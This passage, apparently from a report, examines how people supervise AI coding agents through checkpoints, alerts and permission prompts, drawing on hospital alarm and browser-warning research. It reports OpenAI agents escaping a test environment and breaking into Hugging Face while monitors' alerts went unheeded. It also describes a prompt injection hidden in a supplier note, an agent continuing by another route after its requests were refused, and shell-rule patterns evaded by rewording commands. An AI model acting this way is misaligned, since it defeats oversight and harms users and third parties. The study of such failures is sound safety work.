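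A coding tool that prompted the developer every 20 minutes to confirm they were still supervising would encourage the same habit, and the developer could answer with one click. A question about the work, such as which of two files the agent should change, is harder to answer without looking at the work.

### A timer and a ten-second alert

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), an alert made remote operators supervising automated vehicles less likely to intervene, although designers usually add alerts to make people act. When a vehicle stopped, a timer showed how long it had been standing, and a visual alert appeared after 10 seconds. The experimenters sometimes removed the alert, expecting operators to miss more vehicles that needed help, but operators became more likely to intervene.

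According to the paper, people feel pressure to act when a vehicle is stationary, and feedback about its state reassures them that waiting can be the right response. Operators may also have used the alert as a signal to act, leaving a stopped vehicle alone for the ten seconds before it came. If so, they were relying on silence, and a vehicle that needed help after three seconds would have waited another seven. Operators without the alert had to decide for themselves when a stop had lasted too long, and some may have decided early.

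Developers face a similar decision about whether to stop an agent that has gone quiet. It may have crashed, or it may be halfway through a 20-minute test suite, in which case stopping it wastes the run. A status line such as "running tests, last output 2 minutes ago", combined with an alert only when the silence is unusually long for that command, might prevent some of these interruptions. An alert after ten seconds of silence would come far too early for most test runs.

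### When an agent should check in

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of an agent's questions as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents that booked travel, filled shopping carts and processed documents. Seven disliked confirming the result only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually looked through the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

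The model adds up the time that this takes. In outline, the expected cost of letting the agent run until the next checkpoint is

time to confirm + (chance of an error since the last check × average time to find it, correct it and redo the work)

A longer gap between checkpoints means fewer confirmations, but an error within the gap is more likely and takes more work to fix, because the person has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. The program works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that minimize the expected total work of confirming steps and fixing errors over the whole task.

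Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step job. It has to redo 11 steps if the developer checks only at the end, but only three if they check after step 4. If the mistake comes at step 12 instead, the check after step 4 takes time and finds nothing.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had only the latest steps to consider.

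The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because every task in the comparison contained an error. The model's assumed success rates (87.5% to 93% per step) imply an error in only about two out of three tasks. With a more accurate agent, the checks would be even less valuable.

Participants also watched one agent at a time, and the agent was working for 78% of the measured time. The developer with three agents spends that time on something else. A redo therefore takes less of the developer's time than it took of the participants', and an interruption takes more, because the developer has to leave other work and find their place again. The model includes neither effect. It also treats every step before a successful check as correct, so any later search will exclude an error that the developer overlooked at a checkpoint.

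Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. At a milestone, such as a finished plan or a first working version, the developer has a complete piece of work to judge. However, Shukla and colleagues did not compare how many errors each arrangement catches. Check-ins at milestones can also miss the riskiest moment. The database request comes in the middle of an investigation, so an agent that asked only at milestones would carry out the deletion before telling the developer.

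Shukla and colleagues built an agent, Hedwig, that tries to learn when to ask the developer before acting. It records which actions the developer approves, refuses or corrects, then uses that record to decide whether to take a new action silently, take it and mention it in the summary, or stop and ask. The researchers tested Hedwig on 11 code changes, using invented histories for one cautious and one permissive developer. Another AI model judged which changes needed a check.

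With the cautious history, Hedwig stopped six times and caught all four changes the judge wanted checked. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, stopped twice and missed two of the four. With the permissive history, the judge wanted no checks, but Hedwig still asked four times.

No developers took part in that test, and real approvals are harder to learn from than invented ones. After five approvals in one part of the code, Hedwig asks for approval less often there. If the developer approved those changes without reading them, Hedwig is asking less often even though nobody checked its earlier work. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which may limit the problem.

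### Pausing before an irreversible action

Checking a step afterwards works only if someone can still undo it. Suppose 2% of the agent's requests to rebuild a database are mistakes, and the developer takes two minutes to answer each request. If a backup restores the data in ten minutes, letting the agent act and then report takes an average of 0.2 minutes of repair per request (0.02 × 10), assuming the developer notices the mistake in the report. Pausing for the developer's answer takes ten times as long. If there is no backup and recreating the data takes 20 hours, the expected loss without a pause is 24 minutes per request, so pausing is worthwhile even if the developer catches only half of the mistakes.

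When an action is reversible, reporting it afterward has advantages over pausing for approval. The developer can read several reports together at a convenient time and see what actually happened, whereas a pause shows only the proposed action. A pause also leaves the agent idle until someone answers, unless it has other work it can do, and it no longer protects the developer if the tool treats a missing answer as approval after a time limit.

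In their model, Zhou and colleagues measure the severity of an error by the time needed to redo the work, which does not suit the permanent loss of a file. They suggest that future systems might require a check before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent seems.

Whether an agent should pause also depends on how easily the operator can check the result. The blind computer users interviewed for *Are We There Yet?* (2026) wanted agents to involve them in tasks that were ambiguous, consequential or difficult to verify. An agent may need to pause for an action that a sighted user could check and undo in seconds if its operator would struggle to notice a mistake.

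The effect of a pause also depends on what is in view at that moment. *SEAM* (2026) tested this on agents themselves by copying their runs at the last review page before an action took effect. In one copy the agent carried on, and in the other the researchers first asked it whether the action should go ahead. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points.

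The reduction was 17 to 27 points when the page showed the fact that made the action harmful. Asking changed almost nothing when the agent had read that fact in an email several steps earlier. People may behave differently, but a developer who returns to a request after an hour on other work is in a similar position if the reason to refuse appeared only at the start of the session.

### Alerts before the Hugging Face breach

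In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that lists several alerts from its monitoring systems and how staff responded.

| Alert | What the agents had done by then | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal software store the day before | Staff traced the activity to a test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
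| 5 July | Put so much load on the store that it failed | Staff found the compromise and took the store offline that day; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, then attacked OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests soon after investigating and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The June alert came early, but the people who investigated it decided to let the test continue. The eight-day delay before the store went offline was mainly due to that decision, so a faster monitor would not have shortened it. The 19 July alert came late, six days after the breach had ended, and reported activity on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack against it on 16 July.

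According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The responders in June had less information, and they partly expected to see activity that looked like an attack because the test was meant to find out whether models could exploit security flaws.

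## Repeated alerts and declining attention

After six weeks with the low-threshold monitor, the developer closes an alert about a database command without opening the session. They may have learned from earlier false alarms that such alerts are seldom true, which is the cry-wolf effect. Or they may have seen the same box so often that they closed it before taking in what it said. This is habituation, the weakening of attention to a repeated signal. The developer may also have meant to read the alert but had eleven others waiting and a meeting in five minutes.

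Hospital staff and researchers often call declining attention to alerts "alarm fatigue" or "alert fatigue", whatever the cause. These terms don't help designers choose a remedy, because what works for one cause may do nothing for another.

| Cause | What the developer does | What should help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Sees the alert and assumes it is false | Fewer false alarms, or a quick way to check | A new colour or shape |
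| Habituation | Closes the alert without taking it in | Fewer repeats, or a changing appearance | A more accurate monitor that alerts just as often |
| Too little time | Skims the alert or never reaches it | Fewer alerts, grouping, ranking or more staff | A brighter or louder alert |

People who distrust alerts may not feel tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee said staff did not rely on their system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there". A monitor that everybody ignores could therefore score well on a fatigue survey. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue, and that its exact relation to the number of alarms is unknown.

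### Alarms that need no action

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors issued about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day per occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

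Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types and judged 88.8% of them false. The false-alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping effectively, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. The overall figure may not describe a typical patient, because one patient produced 45% of the alarms. This patient's heartbeat signal was weak in six of the seven available recordings, but the seventh was clear enough for a computer to use, so better software could have prevented many of those alarms.

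An alarm can also be true and need no action. Drew and colleagues examined 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. In 93% of these cases, the rhythm lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to need treatment under the guidelines. In the cardiac unit, 91% of 6,196 alarms about another change in the heart trace lasted less than a minute, too short to suggest a poor blood supply. When positive predictive value is calculated, a brief but real episode counts as a correct alarm, even if the nurse has nothing to treat. Yet nurses could not safely ignore the tachycardia alarms as a group, because the remaining 12 all reported life-threatening events.

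Some alarms repeated what staff already knew. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off 15,296 alarms for that condition and another 15,433 for a high heart rate. The heart rate alarm limit was 130 beats a minute, and the patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135. Over six days in intensive care, the patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour. Nobody raised the limit to 150 or changed the irregular-heartbeat alarm to a silent message, although a nurse could have done both.

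Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Failure to hear an alarm fits habituation better than distrust, but people's memories after a death are weak evidence of what they noticed at the time.

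Answering alarms takes time, even when staff notice and trust every one. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working day reacting to alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. In some cases, staff disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not cope with them.

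### Why an override may be correct

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn about an allergy, an unsuitable dose or an interaction with another drug. A doctor who goes ahead anyway overrides the alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

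The 92% figure may include overrides that were appropriate. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may already plan to monitor the patient for side effects. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) report in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that these are among the most common reasons doctors give. Across the 23 studies they reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

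One of those studies, by Nanji and co-workers, shows how little one can learn from the override rate alone. The last column is the share of alerts that doctors overrode multiplied by the share of those overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
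| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they made about eleven times as many inappropriate overrides of the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates might switch off both, removing many needless allergy alerts but also kidney alerts that doctors should have followed.

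Reviewers' judgements are also an imperfect standard. In Wong and co-workers' intensive care study, reviewers judged 87.5% of overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study. Differences in the patients, the alerts and the reviewers' criteria could all have contributed to this gap. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm from the drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

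A coding tool that counts dismissed alerts has the same limitation. If the developer dismisses 85% of the low-threshold monitor's alerts, they may have recognised every false alarm, or they may have closed alerts at random and missed most of the true ones. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

### Repeated reminders

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two of the causes, overload and desensitisation. They examined how 112 clinicians at a network of New York health centres responded over three and a half years to about 1.3 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more alerts and more complicated work should have accepted alerts less often. If desensitisation was the cause, acceptance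 of a newly introduced reminder should have fallen over the following months.

The results pointed mainly to overload. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would be expected to fall to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a year made no detectable difference, but these are crude measures of time pressure, since a part-time doctor with few patients may be rushed on every day they work.

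Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which does not fit simple overload. They suspect that something they did not measure, such as patients taking many drugs, may explain this.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Of six new reminders, only one showed an early peak followed by a fall. It was about flu vaccination, and patients who came in later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 a year. Some clinicians may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

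Operators can accept repeated alerts less often even when they are still paying attention. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. A doctor who has already considered a question has good reason to give the same answer if nothing has changed. Ancker and colleagues treat such repeats as similar to false alarms because they seldom contain useful information. If that is right, making a repeated reminder look new would waste more of the doctor's time.

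### Browser warnings and changing appearance

Browser makers can count how often people ignore warnings, across far more cases than a laboratory can study. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or deceptive websites and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser could not verify a site's security certificate, people clicked through 33% of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Whether most people heed a security warning therefore depends partly on its design.

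The Firefox and Chrome certificate warnings differed in more than appearance. Firefox required more clicks to continue and, by default, remembered a site that the user had accepted, whereas Chrome could show the same warning again on the next visit. Akhawe and Felt also did not assign people to a browser, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error more often and faster than rarer ones. This could reflect habituation, but it could also reflect distrust. Many certificate errors come from badly configured sites that pose no danger, so clicking through, like overriding a drug alert, is not always a mistake.

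Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured attention more directly by scanning participants' brains and tracking their eyes as they repeatedly viewed warnings over a five-day workweek. Attention declined as the warnings repeated but recovered at least partly between days. It declined much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings changed in appearance. This suggests that distrust was not the only cause of the decline, because changing a warning's appearance does not make it more accurate.

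An alert whose appearance changes loses the advantage of a fixed code like the one on the flight deck. If an agent tool showed an urgent alert in red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, the developer would have to read each one to learn how urgent it was. A designer could keep the colour and shape that show urgency and vary only the layout or the picture. The field experiment lasted three weeks, which is too short to show whether people eventually stop paying attention to changing alerts as well.

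Vance and colleagues did not test AI agents, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people may also pay less attention to agents' approval requests when these repeat. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ye and colleagues (2026) of more than 100 developers, over half of whom accepted harmful code from a coding agent despite explicit warnings.

### Ranking and withholding alerts

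Alert tiers make the most serious alerts the most intrusive. An alert about a dangerous drug combination might block the order, one about a moderate risk might interrupt the doctor, and one about a minor risk might appear as a line of text. The tiers are based on how much harm could follow, unlike the likelihood alarms discussed earlier, which show how probable a problem is.

In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same source of drug interaction alerts. One hospital sorted the alerts into tiers by severity, and the other did not. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the hospital without them. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. The hospital with tiers did not let clinicians proceed past the most severe alerts, so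 the 100% does not show that clinicians agreed with those alerts or read them properly. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

Tiers work only if someone has ranked the alerts well. A "minor" interaction may be dangerous for a particular patient, and the doctor is less likely to notice it in a line of text. A block, however, can delay a doctor who has a good reason to use the combination. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiers, compulsory explanations for overrides and software that learns which alerts to hide have each proved feasible in single-site studies, so it is unclear how well they would work elsewhere.

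A stricter threshold for alerts can reduce distrust. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) tested a program that flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. Experts reviewed 222 of its alerts, and the share they judged correct ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual decisions. Showing only those alerts would give doctors more reason to trust them, but doctors would miss the correct alerts about less unusual decisions.

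Removing irrelevant alerts can also help, though perhaps not by much. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where staff retired irrelevant interaction alerts. Pharmacists there then had fewer alerts to deal with, and their override rate fell from 93% to 86%.

Hiding repeats reduces habituation and the time that alerts take, but it also removes some alerts that clinicians would have accepted. Figures from Ancker and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many. After overriding a reminder, clinicians accepted about 12 of every 100 repeats for the same patient, so hiding those repeats would lose the 12. For drug alerts, the loss would be only about one in 1,000. Hiding repeats after a clinician had accepted the first reminder would lose many more, because clinicians accepted 48% of those. Some tests and vaccinations are due at regular intervals, so a later reminder may be a new request in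 the same words.

A safer rule would hide a repeated alert only until something relevant changes. An alert about a drug dose could return if the patient's kidney function fell. In a coding tool, an alert about deleting a test database could stay hidden while the agent worked on the same disposable copy, and return if the command named a different database. The rule depends on the software detecting every relevant change. If it compared only the text of the command, it might miss that a changed setting now pointed the same command at live data.

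Hospitals can also delay an alarm to see whether the problem goes away. If the cardiac unit in Drew and colleagues' study had waited a minute before sounding the heart-trace alarms, about 5,650 of the 6,196 would never have sounded. The rest would have come a minute late, which may be acceptable for a condition that only counts if it lasts that long. A 30-second delay on ventricular tachycardia alarms would have prevented 93% of the true alarms in their sample, but nurses would have learned about the 12 life-threatening events half a minute later. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for heart-trace and vital-sign alarms.

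More elaborate software uses other information about the patient to decide which alarms to suppress. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a system for patients monitored at home. It can accept an oxygen level of 86% in someone with a known chronic lung disease, but evaluate another patient further if their level falls below 94%. In a simulation, the system suppressed 82 of 98 false alarms. But every case in the test was a false alarm, so a program that suppressed everything would have scored 98 out of 98. A useful test would also include patients who were getting worse and count how many of their alarms the system suppressed.

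### Alarm-rate targets in process control

Oil refineries and chemical plants set limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. Two widely used references are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. Under both, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 expresses this as about 150 alarms a day for each operator and lists about 300 a day as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood, and operators are likely to miss some of them.

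The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows why such limits exist. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody could have read them all, however accurate or noticeable they were.

By this standard, the intensive care units in San Francisco were badly overloaded. They had 187 audible alarms per bed per day, more than the acceptable number for one plant operator, and a nurse may look after more than one patient. The comparison is approximate because many bedside alarms stop on their own within seconds.

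ISA-18.2 also limits alarms to conditions that need a timely response from the operator, so a message that an agent has finished correcting spelling would not qualify. The message could go in a notification list like Warp's, though the developer might never open it.

A target for the alert rate does not measure whether alerts are true. The low-threshold monitor issues 58.5 alerts a week, or about one every 41 minutes in a 40-hour week. This is well within the target of at most one every ten minutes, although 85% of the alerts are false. The target also does not include how long each response takes. If every check takes five minutes, one alert every ten minutes would use up half of the developer's day. A manager can meet the target by switching off any alerts, including useful ones.

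Weekly averages also hide bursts of alerts. If a shared service fails, all three agents may stop in the same minute, and each may send several alerts about errors it caused. Grouping these into one alert, such as "three agents stopped: test server unavailable", would save the developer from working out that the errors share a cause. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* similarly wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

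An alert that combines test results has to wait for the slowest test, so a dangerous result that arrives early needs its own alert. Grouping can also hide a problem that has a different cause from the others. If two agents stop because of the server and a third stops because it deleted a file that the tests need, the developer may restart the server and never look for the missing file.

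## Permission prompts and what they show

A permission prompt, unlike an ordinary alert, pauses the agent's work until someone answers, so developers have a reason to answer quickly or turn prompts off.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production systems used prompts to ask for approval while the agent worked. The other six kept people involved through written rules or limits on what the agent could access.

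### What triggers a prompt

A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the program that carries out the actions the model requests. When the model requests an edit to a file, the harness checks its rules and then makes the edit, blocks it or prompts the developer for permission. The harness passes the result back to the model, which requests the next action. One session can include hundreds of these cycles.

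Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the rules in six harnesses:

| | Editing a project file | Using a file outside the project | Built-in rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | On, can fall back |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
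| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, can fall back |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

The same edit to the payment code would bring up a prompt in Claude Code but not in Cursor. A developer who switches from Claude Code to Cursor could wrongly assume that the change is minor because no prompt appears.

The first two columns cover only the harness's own file tools. Agents also run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, and harnesses check these by comparing the text with a list of patterns. A rule against the deletion command `rm` does not match a line of Python that deletes the same file. Whether a prompt appears can therefore depend on how the agent writes the command.

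A sandbox limits which files a command can reach, no matter how the agent words the command. But some legitimate commands need files outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, harnesses that can run it outside prompt the operator again for permission to rerun it without that protection.

### What the prompt says and what "yes" covers

Prompts usually show the command, but its effect may be hard to tell from that. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for both words. One option was to approve the script and not be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Codex matches users' own rules against the start of a command, so choosing this option could also allow later edits to different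 files without a prompt.

A short command can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine. The request to rebuild the test database could include only a script's name, with no indication of which database the script deletes.

Developers can usually approve an action once, approve similar actions for the rest of the session, or tell the tool to stop asking. The two broader options save time by approving future requests the developer has not seen. Wang and colleagues warn that clicks on "always allow" gradually widen an agent's access, and that the systems they examined have no systematic way to narrow it.

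Setting names can also mislead. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, but it still created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw a folder permission from an earlier session, and reopening that session restored the access.

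### How developers answer

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). As with overridden drug alerts, the rate alone does not show carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

Developers' own accounts give more reason for concern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of the 203 coding-agent users surveyed said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

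Code review cannot make up for a careless approval, because some actions leave no trace in the code. An agent might fix a bug perfectly but also read a password and send it elsewhere. Respondents were most relaxed about access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review, compared with 21% for secrets and other sensitive files.

People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Respondents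 who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive data without close review.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers excluded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. The percentages may not apply to developers in general, and they don't show whether people approved anything harmful.

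Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they decide. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges (77%) and with unexpected requests (64%).

Nearly all of them (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, although 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Both preferences are reasonable, but a prompt for permission to read a folder may not show that the folder contains a password. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task, but they can only judge the fit if the prompt makes the request's purpose clear.

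One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking for permission and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out the whole approach.

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of file misuse by agents, which show the consequences of poor approvals. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not told them what they needed to know. A few reports involved both.

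These counts do not measure how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions also used it. A prompt also might not have prevented the harm in every one of the 80 cases, because some users might have approved the action anyway.

### Why repeated approval need not mean growing trust

A developer who approves 50 database commands in a row may trust the agent more than before, but they may also be bored, late for a meeting or confident that a backup exists. The tool records the same 50 clicks in each case, so the record alone doesn't show whether the developer's trust has increased.

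Salerno and colleagues heard several of these explanations. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left to deliver some work, they would not read anything. Others relaxed because the agent ran in a sandbox, so their trust was partly in the sandbox. Trust in the agent does matter to some people, since about a third of the survey respondents watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. A similar share said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, which could reflect habituation as much as trust.

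A tool that learns from past approvals, as Hedwig does, can treat approvals given out of tiredness as a preference. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval alone should not be taken to mean that the user wants the tool to decide in future.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites Anthropic's records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Growing trust alone doesn't explain this pattern either. These users may have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. Interrupting can work for a misguided edit, but it is too late once the agent has sent a password.

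### Showing the consequence of several steps

A user can read a permission prompt carefully and still approve something they had forbidden. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and these lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw rows.

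Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt, each with a different group of 20 people:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact inputs to the tool, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log version also quoted the user's original instructions and listed every earlier event in order.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result of the action.

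In the invoice example, the ledger repeats the user's restriction word for word and shows the file's history beside the pending action. Just above the buttons, it displays a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. Users can open the events behind this statement. The ledger does not show whether the action breaks the restriction, so users have to judge that themselves.

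The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests, for a total of 960.

| | Conventional | Detailed | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
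| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Compared with the conventional prompt, the log prevented 27 unsafe approvals out of 120, and the ledger prevented another 10.

The benefit of that last step is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points relative to the log, after adjusting for differences between tasks and participants. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

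People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the prompts included more information, so some of the fall in unsafe approvals could reflect greater suspicion of every request. Better comprehension suggests that this was not the whole explanation. The ledger took about twice as long to use as the conventional prompt and felt more demanding. It was a little faster than the log, perhaps because people had less to piece together.

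The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they had the log or the ledger. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

The trade-off would also change if unsafe requests were rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment. With the ledger, they would stop about three more unsafe actions than with the conventional prompt, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and, if the median times are typical, take nearly five more hours. That could be a good trade for transfers of customer data but a poor one for edits to a throwaway script.

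### Rules that users write in advance

Developers can avoid some prompts by setting rules before the agent starts. Claude Code, for example, accepts rules to allow, ask about or deny particular tools, commands and file locations, and the harness enforces them. Instructions written for the model are weaker because they work only if the model follows them. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which an agent ignored such instructions and 28 in which, during a long session, the instructions had dropped out of its context, the text the model can still draw on.

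People may also be reluctant to settle decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this by having 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

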